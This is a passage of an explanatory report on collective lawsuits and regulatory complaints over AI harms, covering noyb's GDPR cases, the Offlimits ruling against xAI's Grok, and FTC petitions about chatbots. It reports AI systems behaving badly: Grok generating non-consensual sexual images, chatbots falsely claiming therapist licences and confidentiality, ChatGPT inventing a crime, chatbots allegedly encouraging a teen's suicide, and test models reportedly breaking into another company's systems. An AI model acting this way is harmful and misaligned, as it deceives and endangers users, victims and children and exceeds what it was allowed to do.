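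Dutch judges have been more generous. In 2025 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that people can claim collectively for non-material damage under the GDPR. But the GDPR's mandate requirement may still rule out opt-out claims for money. According to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity*, that depends on a case about Amazon (C-523/25) before the EU's Court of Justice. Dutch cases are also slow. SOMI sued TikTok in the Netherlands in 2021, and the case had still not reached the merits when the law firm CMS reviewed it.

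### Noyb's register and the CRIF case

Noyb is a qualified entity in Austria and Ireland, so it can seek injunctions that apply across the EU. On 14 May 2025 it announced that it had sent Meta a letter demanding an end to the training plan. It also threatened to claim damages, and calculated that Meta could owe €200 billion, at €500 for each of roughly 400 million users. The claim in *Lloyd* also multiplied a uniform sum by the number of users, and the Berlin ruling shows how easily that approach can fail.

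In November 2026, 18 months after the letter, noyb still described the Meta injunction as "planned" in the list of collective actions that it must publish by law. The group has said it has years to bring a claim for damages, and full proceedings do not require the urgency that SOMI could not show. But Meta can keep training in the meantime, and any organisation that sues now has to persuade judges to disagree with the Cologne court's detailed ruling in Meta's favour.

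The only action noyb had filed was against CRIF, a credit-scoring company. Noyb applied to the Commercial Court in Vienna for an injunction on 9 June 2026, naming CRIF "and Partners" as defendants. It alleges that CRIF collects data about most people in Austria and generates and uses credit scores in breach of several provisions of the GDPR. The court has not yet recorded an outcome on the list. Noyb also plans to claim compensation from CRIF and to seek an injunction against SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which it accuses of keeping data that should have been deleted long ago.

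CRIF may be an easier opponent than Meta. A credit score can prevent somebody from getting a loan or a phone contract, which is a more concrete effect than the possibility that a model will retain a post. The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores may also help. Unlike Lloyd, noyb has split the case, and can leave the question of what each Austrian lost to the compensation claim.

### False statements by ChatGPT

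Noyb has also complained about inaccurate personal data in AI output. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, had told him that it could not correct the date and could only block answers about him, which would also have hidden accurate information. Noyb argued that this broke the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. The Austrian authority passed the case to its Irish counterpart, which was still handling it in March 2025.

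That month noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, but it gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. OpenAI had since connected ChatGPT to web search, and it no longer repeated the story. Noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model.

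Both men could prove the error themselves, since they knew the truth and could save ChatGPT's answer. They needed noyb mainly for its legal knowledge and persistence. To show that ChatGPT often invents crimes, however, noyb would have to ask it about thousands of people and check every answer, or persuade a regulator to examine OpenAI's records.

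## Sexual images made by Grok: Offlimits v xAI

Anyone on X could see the sexual images Grok posted, whereas ChatGPT gave its false answers about the two men in private conversations. Elon Musk announced on or around 29 December 2025 that X users could have Grok edit pictures on the platform. People used it to make sexual images of women and children, which Ofcom began investigating in January. Users and journalists exposed the problem within days, so no campaign group had to discover it. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, received a surge of reports and sued because it thought regulators were acting too slowly, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*.

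The judgment of the Amsterdam District Court (2026) gives most of the timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Musk announces image editing with Grok |
| 9 January 2026 | Only paying users can still generate images |
| 14 January | X says it has stopped Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothes |
| 16 January | The Guardian reports that it could still make such videos and post them on X |
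| 20 January | Date by which xAI says it had further safeguards in place |
| 4 February | Offlimits sends xAI and X a demand letter |
| 24 February | Offlimits serves the summonses |
| 9 March | Offlimits meets the companies' lawyers and tests Grok again |
| 12 March | Hearing |
| 26 March | Judgment |

The judge ruled 30 days after the summonses, whereas the SyRI coalition waited almost two years. Offlimits used a *kort geding*, an urgent Dutch procedure in which a judge decides whether a claim is plausible enough to justify an interim order. A court could still reach a different conclusion in full proceedings.

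### Three million images

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American campaign group. It estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days to 8 January, of which 23,338 appeared to depict children. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) explains that the group took a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly, and sorted them with the help of AI. It counted 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group then scaled these up:

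12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Because the sample is so large, the sampling error in the first figure is only about 30,000 either way. The second figure is based on 101 images, so its error is much larger in proportion. Its plausible range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, so 23,338 is more precise than the sample supports.

Sorting errors could affect the result more than chance. If the software wrongly labelled one image in a thousand as a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. Deciding what counts as sexualised also depends partly on judgement. A more conservative review by The New York Times (2026) found that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The review covered nine days and counted only women, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

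Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine who had consented. If a woman had Grok edit her own photo to show her in a bikini, the result would count towards the 3 million. The estimate shows that Grok was producing sexual images on an enormous scale, but not how many were unlawful. It also describes early January, and Offlimits had to persuade a judge in March that an order was still needed.

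### Suing without a victim

A woman depicted in a fake nude doesn't need statistics to show she was harmed, but she has to find the image first, and a lawsuit may draw more attention to it. Even if she wins, the order may cover only her own image and not stop Grok from generating fake nudes of other people.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise EU rules for relying on victims to find and report such images. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Others had, for example, a page with their name and a link to an undressing app. Many of the 50 may not know about these pages, which supports the researchers' call for stronger collective redress.

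Offlimits sued under Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code, as the SyRI coalition had. The judge applied the lighter test in paragraph 6 of that article because the foundation had an idealistic purpose and did not ask for damages. The judge held that Offlimits therefore did not have to name the people it represented or show that there were enough of them. Its articles of association, its non-profit character and the connection with the Netherlands were sufficient. The ruling avoids the head-counting that Dutch practitioners had criticised in idealistic claims.

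The foundation could also act on behalf of people whom Grok had not yet undressed in images, and object to sexual images of children who do not exist. No individual could have given it a mandate for the claim about invented children, because an invented child has no rights to enforce. Offlimits based that claim on general Dutch tort law, which forbids conduct that society considers improper even where no statute covers it. For images of real people, it relied on the GDPR, because Grok has to process a person's photograph to undress them.

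The companies objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough to settle the matter through talks, as Dutch law requires. The objection failed because the companies had not answered Offlimits' letter of 4 February until after it sued.

Part of the judge's reasoning on jurisdiction looks more vulnerable. The GDPR lets a person sue in the country where she lives, and the judge treated Offlimits as that person. But the GDPR protects only individuals' data, and Offlimits is a foundation. A higher court might want a better explanation of why this rule lets an organisation sue an American company in Amsterdam.

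### The tests of 9 March

On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok let people make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. At a meeting three days later, Offlimits replied that its own tests showed otherwise. The lawyers then asked in writing which account and tool it had used, and for the exact instructions, dates and results.

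Offlimits tested Grok again after the meeting and sent examples on 11 March, the day before the hearing. In one test, Grok turned a photograph of a real person into a sexualised video of them. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made the video without checking for consent, or that this involved personal data. The judge provisionally found that the video infringed the person's privacy and GDPR rights, which made it plausible that Grok still facilitated such images.

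Another test produced images of an invented girl who Offlimits said was about 14. The judge thought one image was clearly sexualised but could not establish that it showed a minor, and did not decide its legal status. The judge considered it enough that users could evidently test the limits of what Grok would make.

The court gave weight to Offlimits making the video on the same day as the companies' denial, but the judgment's summary of the facts dates the denial to the letter of 6 March. The discrepancy makes little difference, because the companies maintained the denial at the hearing.

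Offlimits's tests gave the judge reasonable grounds to doubt that Grok's safeguards worked, and the companies then had to show that they did. Offlimits did not have to show how often the safeguards failed. The companies said they had repeated Offlimits's requests and that Grok's feature on X had refused them. But Grok was also available through its own website and app, and the judge could not see why the January safeguards apparently did not cover the app. The companies had not tried requests that mentioned a child's age, because that is illegal. The judge said this was hard to reconcile with their certainty that Grok could not produce such material.

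The argument that most damaged xAI's own case was that nobody can guarantee a perfect safeguard. This is probably true, but xAI also claimed that it was impossible to make these images with Grok, and the judge noted that the two claims could not both be right.

The refused requests were weak evidence for another reason, which the judgment does not discuss. A chatbot may respond differently to the same request on different occasions. Suppose a safeguard blocks 95% of attempts. Somebody who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one image:

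1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Somebody who tries five times has a 77% chance of seeing five refusals. Offlimits and the companies could both have reported their results honestly.

Refusals are strong evidence that a safeguard works only when there are many of them. If *n* independent attempts all fail, then by a common rule of thumb the true success rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, xAI would need about 30,000 refusals in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of request that its testers had thought of, and users who want these images will try other kinds. A company can automate tests on this scale much more easily than a foundation can, which is a good reason to make the company prove that its safeguards work.

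One video was strong evidence against xAI because the company had claimed that such videos were impossible. If xAI had instead claimed to block 99.9% of attempts, the video would have been consistent with that claim, and the judge would have had to consider how much failure the law allows.

Anyone with an account can run this kind of test, and Offlimits did so without access to the model, leaked documents or court-ordered disclosure. The method works best when each bad result is a wrong in itself, which is why a single video was enough to prove something about Grok. One rejected application proved almost nothing about a hiring tool. Testers also have to stay within the law, and Offlimits faced the same prohibition on making child sexual abuse material that the companies cited as their reason for not testing. Its images of an invented girl of uncertain age show how difficult it is to collect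 clear proof without committing an offence.

### Who is responsible for the images

The companies also argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that this did not rule out an order, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the obvious party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them alongside the users.

This makes an injunction easier to obtain but leaves a question open for victims who want compensation. Jahangir connects the ruling to *Russmedia*, a December 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held platform operators jointly responsible under the GDPR for sensitive personal data in users' posts. *Russmedia* could help those victims, though the Amsterdam judgment does not mention it.

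xAI has not given up the argument. In July 2026 it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, its first lawsuit of this kind, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. Someone who asks for such an image does bear responsibility for it. But suing users one at a time cannot prevent what a change to Grok would prevent for everybody.

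In Amsterdam the companies said they shared the foundation's aims, which reduced the dispute to whether they were doing enough. A few months later xAI asked an American court to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes, the first such ban in the United States. Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026) reports that the ban remains in force while xAI pursues its constitutional challenge. The challenge makes xAI's assurances in Amsterdam somewhat less convincing, although a company can oppose a particular law and still dislike what it prohibits.

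### The orders and whether xAI obeyed them

The judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images in which people living in the Netherlands are undressed without their explicit consent. The judge also prohibited it from making, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. X's Irish company, which runs the platform in Europe, may not offer Grok on X while xAI breaches either prohibition. The same restriction applies to X's American company only if xAI breaches the first prohibition, because the judge had no jurisdiction over pictures of invented people that circulate outside the Netherlands.

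All three companies had to confirm in writing how they had complied. Each must pay Offlimits €100,000 for every day it breaks the orders against it, up to €10 million. The judge also awarded Offlimits €2,227 in costs.

The judgment protects only residents of the Netherlands from being undressed in images made by Grok. But a photograph rarely shows where somebody lives, so xAI would find it difficult to obey without blocking such images of everybody, wherever the user is. Offlimits (2026) goes further than the judgment and says that the ruling applies worldwide because Grok does not check where people live.

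The judge answered the point about imperfect safeguards by saying that the companies would owe nothing if they made the images impossible to generate, as they said they had. This used their own claim against them, but the judge didn't address what happens if a careful company still fails once in a million attempts. xAI could avoid the risk by preventing Grok from editing any photographs of people, but users would then lose harmless edits too, such as a new background for a family photograph.

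It is unclear whether xAI complied. No appeal, penalty payment or written confirmation seems to have become public by early December 2026. A breach would also be hard to prove, because the order depends on where the person in the picture lives. Offlimits would need an image of a Dutch resident who had not consented. It can hardly make one itself, since that is what it went to court to stop, so it would probably have to rely on victims coming forward.

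### A feed without profiling

Another Dutch foundation, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had already shown that a penalty of this kind can change a large platform. It sued Meta under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, complaining that Facebook and Instagram made it hard to choose a feed that does not depend on profiling and did not remember the choice when users closed the app. In October 2025 a judge gave Meta two weeks to fix this, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million. The Gerechtshof Amsterdam (2026), the city's court of appeal, first suspended the order until the end of 2025. Meta said it had made the changes on 6 January, though about 4% of users would have to wait until mid-March.

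By the time the appeal judges ruled on 10 March, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, though it said it still disagreed and would contest the finding in full proceedings. The judges raised the limit on penalties from €5 million to €10 million because Meta could reach the lower limit too quickly for the penalty to be an adequate incentive, but they refused the €100 million that Bits of Freedom wanted. They also rejected the group's complaint that the small arrow that opens the menu of feeds on Instagram's iPhone app was too obscure. Any user can check whether Meta has changed these settings, which is much easier than checking that Grok never generates images that undress a Dutch resident.

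### The European Commission and the new ban

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, opened an investigation into Grok on X on 26 January 2026, nine days before Offlimits sent its demand letter. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the Commission had announced no outcome by 3 December. The Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements took more than two and a half years to reach provisional findings, from April 2024 to 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Grok investigation takes as long, provisional findings will arrive in the second half of 2028.

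The Commission has a harder job than the Amsterdam judge had, because it must decide whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok across the EU. It can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It can also examine how the failure came about, whereas an order to stop producing certain images does not require X to explain why it overlooked them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Amsterdam judge also considered the two closely integrated, because users can move between them in a click or two.

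The EU has banned undressing tools through an amendment to the AI Act. The European Parliament adopted its position on the ban on the day of the Amsterdam judgment, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with the €30 million that the three companies could owe Offlimits between them.

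The ban also deals with imperfect safeguards more fully than the Amsterdam order does. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has "adequate technical safeguards", such as abuse detection. That seems to allow a system that occasionally fails, so there will be arguments about what is adequate. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

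NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but the sites may be harder to stop than xAI. Shultz and colleagues say that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based outside Europe, whose owners may ignore a court. The Commission has started with the platforms where such apps can spread, asking Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent it (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026).

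Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not enforced its existing rules. The Amsterdam ruling gives her some support, since the judge needed only the GDPR and ordinary tort law. A specific ban could still make the next lawsuit simpler, because an organisation would not have to argue that making an image is unlawful processing of personal data. It is less certain that qualified entities can enforce the ban through the Representative Actions Directive, because the Directive protects consumers and a woman whom a stranger undresses with Grok may never have used Grok herself.

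American authorities have begun to use the campaigners' research in their own cases. In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, the parent company of xAI and X, alleging that it knowingly failed to block these images while promoting its protections. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Virginia's complaint cites CCDH's estimate. Unlike Offlimits, the states will have to prove what the company knew, so they will need its internal records as well as publicly visible images.

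## Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission about chatbots

Unlike the states that sued over Grok, American campaign groups have no power to enforce consumer law. But they, like anyone else, can petition the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers in most industries, to investigate a company. The FTC does not have to answer a petition, whereas British regulators must respond to a super-complaint.

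Since 2023 campaigners have complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about ChatGPT, the companion app Replika and chatbots that pose as therapists. The FTC later opened inquiries into several chatbot companies. The complaints may have contributed to this, but newspapers, state attorneys general and bereaved parents were also pressing these companies, and the parents often had better evidence.

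### What a petition can start

Encode, an American youth organisation that campaigns on AI, says it filed its complaint about Replika under an FTC rule, 16 CFR § 2.2. The rule lets any person or organisation request an investigation by sending a signed statement of the alleged violation, with whatever evidence they have. The sender doesn't need official status or to have suffered any harm, and does not become a party to any case that follows.

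The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". If it takes up a complaint, it can issue *civil investigative demands*, a kind of subpoena that can compel executives to testify or a company to hand over documents. It can then sue, settle or refer the matter to the Justice Department. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act it can also order companies to answer questions for a study, without accusing them of anything.

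The FTC can use settlements to make companies delete algorithms they built from people's data. *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), a web page where the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) tracks its own complaint, cites two such settlements, from 2021 and 2022.

The FTC can also choose not to act on a complaint. It usually keeps investigations confidential, so a group that hears nothing cannot tell whether officials have dropped its complaint or are working on it. A court is unlikely to intervene, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

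Suing the company instead is also difficult. The FTC Act gives private parties no right to sue, and a federal court will hear a group's claim under another law only if the group has *standing*, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. In *FDA v Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to make an abortion drug easier to obtain. They neither prescribed nor took the drug, but the associations argued that they had been injured because they had spent money and effort on studies and on informing the public. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning.

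A group that spends months testing chatbots has incurred this kind of expense. Offlimits, which sued over Grok without a victim among the claimants, would probably have failed in an American federal court. But an association can sue on behalf of a member who was harmed, and the Supreme Court left in place a 1982 ruling in favour of a housing charity after a landlord's lies disrupted its counselling service. State and local courts can set their own rules, and the District of Columbia lets some public interest groups sue over unfair trade practices. For most groups, though, petitioning the FTC is much easier than suing.

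### OpenAI's own warnings

CAIDP, a non-profit research group in Washington, sent the FTC a 46-page complaint on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The group asked for an investigation and for a halt to further commercial releases until OpenAI had adequate safeguards.

CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) quotes at length from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and its *system card*, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and safety measures. OpenAI wrote in these documents that GPT-4 could reproduce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations for certain marginalized groups" and that OpenAI's safeguards were "limited" and "brittle". CAIDP had not tested GPT-4 on a large scale or collected reports from users. For the risk to children, it cited a senator's letter about My AI, a chatbot made by Snap. My AI had given researchers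 posing as a 13-year-old girl suggestions on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man.

A company's own admissions are convenient evidence because it can hardly dispute them. But OpenAI had admitted what GPT-4 might do, which doesn't establish how often it did so or whether anyone was harmed. Quoting a company's published warnings to accuse it of deception is also awkward. A charge of unfairness fits better, because a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Even then, companies might write less frank system cards if a regulator punished them for frank ones.

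In May 2023 a CAIDP fellow told the FTC commissioners at a public meeting that the group had not received an acknowledgement of its complaint. It still had none on 10 July, when it sent further material. Later that month newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. CAIDP says the FTC's demand for documents "closely traces" its complaint, because both cover bias, transparency, privacy, safety and deception.

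The overlap between CAIDP's complaint and the FTC's investigation is weak evidence that the complaint influenced the FTC. The complaint covered most of what worried people about ChatGPT, so any broad investigation would have overlapped with it. Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT the day after CAIDP filed, and by July authorities in eight other countries were also looking into OpenAI. CAIDP may have added to the pressure, but it did not get the halt it asked for, and OpenAI has released many models since. Claims Journal (2025) described the investigation as still open in September 2025, and the FTC does not appear to have announced an outcome.

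### Replika's advertisements

In January 2025, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) complained to the FTC about Luka, the maker of Replika, which offers AI friends, girlfriends and boyfriends to millions of users. Much of their evidence came from Luka's advertising. According to *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), the advertisements misstated scientific research and made unsupported claims about mental health, language teaching and financial coaching. The groups also alleged that some advertisements carried testimonials from invented people, with real people's social media handles attached to make them look genuine.

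The groups also examined how the app sold subscriptions. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) describes a chatbot that sends a blurred "romantic" picture and, when the user clicks on it, an invitation to pay for the premium version. The complaint alleges that similar invitations arrive during emotionally or sexually charged conversations.

The allegations about advertising, such as the use of invented testimonials, can be proved from the advertisements themselves, without a comparison group. The claim that Replika makes people dependent is harder to prove, and campaigners cite published research to support it. Chow mentions a 2023 study in which Replika's chatbots sped up relationships by "giving presents" and starting conversations about love, and users became attached in as little as two weeks. Other studies linked such apps to addiction and social anxiety, though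 some also noted that the apps could help people. Lonely and anxious people may be more likely to download a companion app, so the link alone cannot show which came first.

The FTC does not appear to have announced any action against Luka. Chow had doubted that the agency would do much under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who wrote in 2024 that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses".

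Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million about four months after the FTC complaint, partly for inadequate age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). But the authority had been pursuing Replika since February 2023, so the complaint probably had little to do with the fine.

### Chatbots with false licences

The Consumer Federation of America's complaint had the strongest evidence of the three. On 10 June 2025, the federation, an association of consumer groups, and 21 other organisations wrote to the FTC and to the attorneys general and therapist licensing boards of every state and the District of Columbia. They complained about Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to.

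In April 2025 the news site 404 Media published a conversation in which a Meta chatbot character claimed to be a licensed psychologist and gave a licence number. Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) cites that report and adds its own tests of the most popular therapy character on each service.

Meta's character claimed to be licensed in the District of Columbia, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 other jurisdictions. The "secure link" it offered for verifying the licences led to a web page that did not exist. Character.AI's most popular therapist, with more than 46 million interactions, also claimed to be licensed. When the testers asked for a licence number, it said the profession's code of ethics forbade giving one. Meta's character said conversations were "completely confidential", and the Character.AI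 therapist promised confidentiality except where the law required disclosure. But the companies' policies let them use what people typed for purposes such as marketing and product development.

In the most informative test, the complainants created their own character, a "Trauma therapist", and stated in its description that it had no licence. The character still said it had one in North Carolina and gave the number 5255, but the state's social work board had nobody registered under that number. Character.AI could have blamed a character's false claims on the user who wrote its description. Here the complainants had written the opposite, so the false claim must have come from the model or from the way Character.AI had set it up.

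The groups also tested ChatGPT, which did not claim to have a licence or promise confidentiality. This suggests a company can prevent such claims, though one conversation is not enough to tell how reliably.

A few conversations were enough here, as they were for Offlimits, because each false claim to hold a licence is deceptive in itself. But the tests could not measure how many people believed the characters or went without a real therapist as a result. The 46 million figure is for interactions rather than people, and many users may have known they were talking to a program, since Character.AI displayed a small warning at the start.

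The clearest follow-up to the complaint came in Texas, where Attorney General Ken Paxton announced in August 2025 that he was investigating the same two services for misleading children with supposed mental health care. (Mills dates this to March 2026.) Paxton had received the complaint ten weeks earlier, and his allegation closely resembles it. But he acted four days after Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children, and that story may have influenced him more.

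### What prompted the FTC

The table sets the FTC's main steps against the most recent of the three complaints.

| FTC step | Most recent complaint | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023: press reports of an investigation into OpenAI | CAIDP, over 3 months earlier | Italy's ban and other foreign inquiries |
| January 2025: referral of a case about Snap's My AI to the Justice Department | CAIDP, 21 months earlier | The FTC's own investigation of Snap |
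| September 2025: information orders to seven companies | Consumer Federation of America, 3 months earlier | Press investigations and a family's lawsuit |
| October 2026: demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Consumer Federation of America, 16 months earlier | Security incidents and action by the states |

EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) describes the Snap referral, which came 12 days before the Replika complaint. The FTC was therefore already concerned about chatbots and children when it received the two 2025 complaints.

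In September 2025, the FTC used section 6(b) to order Google's parent company Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the developer of Character.AI to answer questions about how their companion chatbots affect children. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* attributes the agency's concern to "media reports" and mentions no complaint. Two of the three commissioners published statements, and neither cites a petition from a campaign group. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) cites The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) begins with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents had sued OpenAI 15 days before the FTC adopted the resolution.

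The choice of companies supports the same conclusion. The FTC did not question Luka, as it presumably would have if the Replika complaint had prompted the study. It did question both companies named in the therapist complaint, but newspapers had been writing about them too.

Officials may still have read the complaints without citing them, and campaigners also reached the FTC indirectly. The Tech Justice Law Project, which signed both 2025 complaints, helped bring the Raine lawsuit that Meador quotes. A newspaper story he cites in a footnote, about fake celebrities on Character.AI, reported tests by two other campaign groups. Campaigners' evidence seems to have had more effect through newspapers and lawsuits than through complaints.

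The 2026 demands have even less to do with the petitions. In September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies over safety. Axios' *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident therefore cannot have started the investigation, though it may have widened it.

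On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Axios' *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports. The campaigners also raised marketing and privacy, but the FTC normally asks about both. The agency declined to comment further on the investigation, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

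Politics may have played a part. Ferguson has accused AI companies of scaring the public into supporting new rules that would keep out smaller competitors, and Anthropic has told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny.

The states have stayed closer to the campaigners' complaints. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported a joint investigation by several states in June. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. No public document seems to credit the June 2025 complaint, but sending it to every state was sensible because a campaign group then needs only one interested official out of dozens.

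### Parents with the conversations

Parents who sue over a chatbot may have months of messages as evidence, whereas the rejected applicant in the screening example had one letter and could prove almost nothing. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in Florida in 2024 after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. She found his conversations and sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Adam Raine left no note, but his parents could read his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege it helped him explore ways to die and discouraged him from feeling he owed it to anyone to survive.

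These parents could show, without a survey or access to the model, what the chatbot had told their child. They had also been injured themselves, so the rule under which the Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine lost did not bar them.

A family's lawsuit can also address a systemic harm. In American product liability law, a person injured by a badly designed product can sue without showing how many others it injured. If Character.AI designed its chatbots to keep lonely teenagers talking and gave them poor safeguards, that design affected every teenager who used the app. So the claim that only organisations can prove systemic harm holds for harms that appear only in a comparison, such as a lower acceptance rate, but much less for harms that leave the victim with a full record.

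In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed. The judge said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, and she accepted that the app was a product for the claims about its design. In its complaint, the Consumer Federation of America overstates the ruling by saying it established that a chatbot's output has no protection as free speech.

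Mills reports that in January 2026 families settled five lawsuits over chatbots and teenage suicide. Garcia's appears to have been among them. The terms are not public, no jury heard the evidence, and no court found Character.AI liable. No verdict in the Raine case seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

The companies changed their products while the cases were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the change, so the lawsuits were probably one cause among several. Still, the companies made more changes in the two years after Garcia sued than Luka is known to have made because of the Replika complaint.

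The Tech Justice Law Project provided legal help in both Garcia's case and the Raines', but the evidence that started each case came from the family.

### How often it happens

A saved conversation can show that a chatbot encouraged one child to harm himself. It cannot show how many other children received similar replies, or whether he would have died anyway. Counting deaths would not settle this easily either. Suppose ten million teenagers use a chatbot and, in a typical year, 6 teenagers in every 100,000 die by suicide. About 600 of the users would die that year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by 5%, there would be 30 more deaths. But chance alone typically moves a total of 600 by about

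√600 ≈ 24

in either direction, so a researcher could easily miss the increase. Nobody could tell from the total which 30 deaths the chatbot had caused.

Lawsuits also give a one-sided sample. A teenager whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline has no reason to sue, and parents who cannot unlock their child's phone may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The cases therefore cannot show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. A regulator needs to know that to decide what to require for all users, although a court can decide whether a company wronged one family without it.

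The companies have much better data. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations in a given week that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gave harmful replies, and outsiders cannot check it.

In its 2025 orders, the FTC asked companies for some of the missing numbers. Holyoak listed these as users' ages, the time users spend with companion chatbots and how common sexually themed interactions with minors are. FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave the companies 45 days to answer. The FTC usually publishes a report after such a study, but Claims Journal notes that this can take years. No report seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

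## What the complaints cost and what a win was worth

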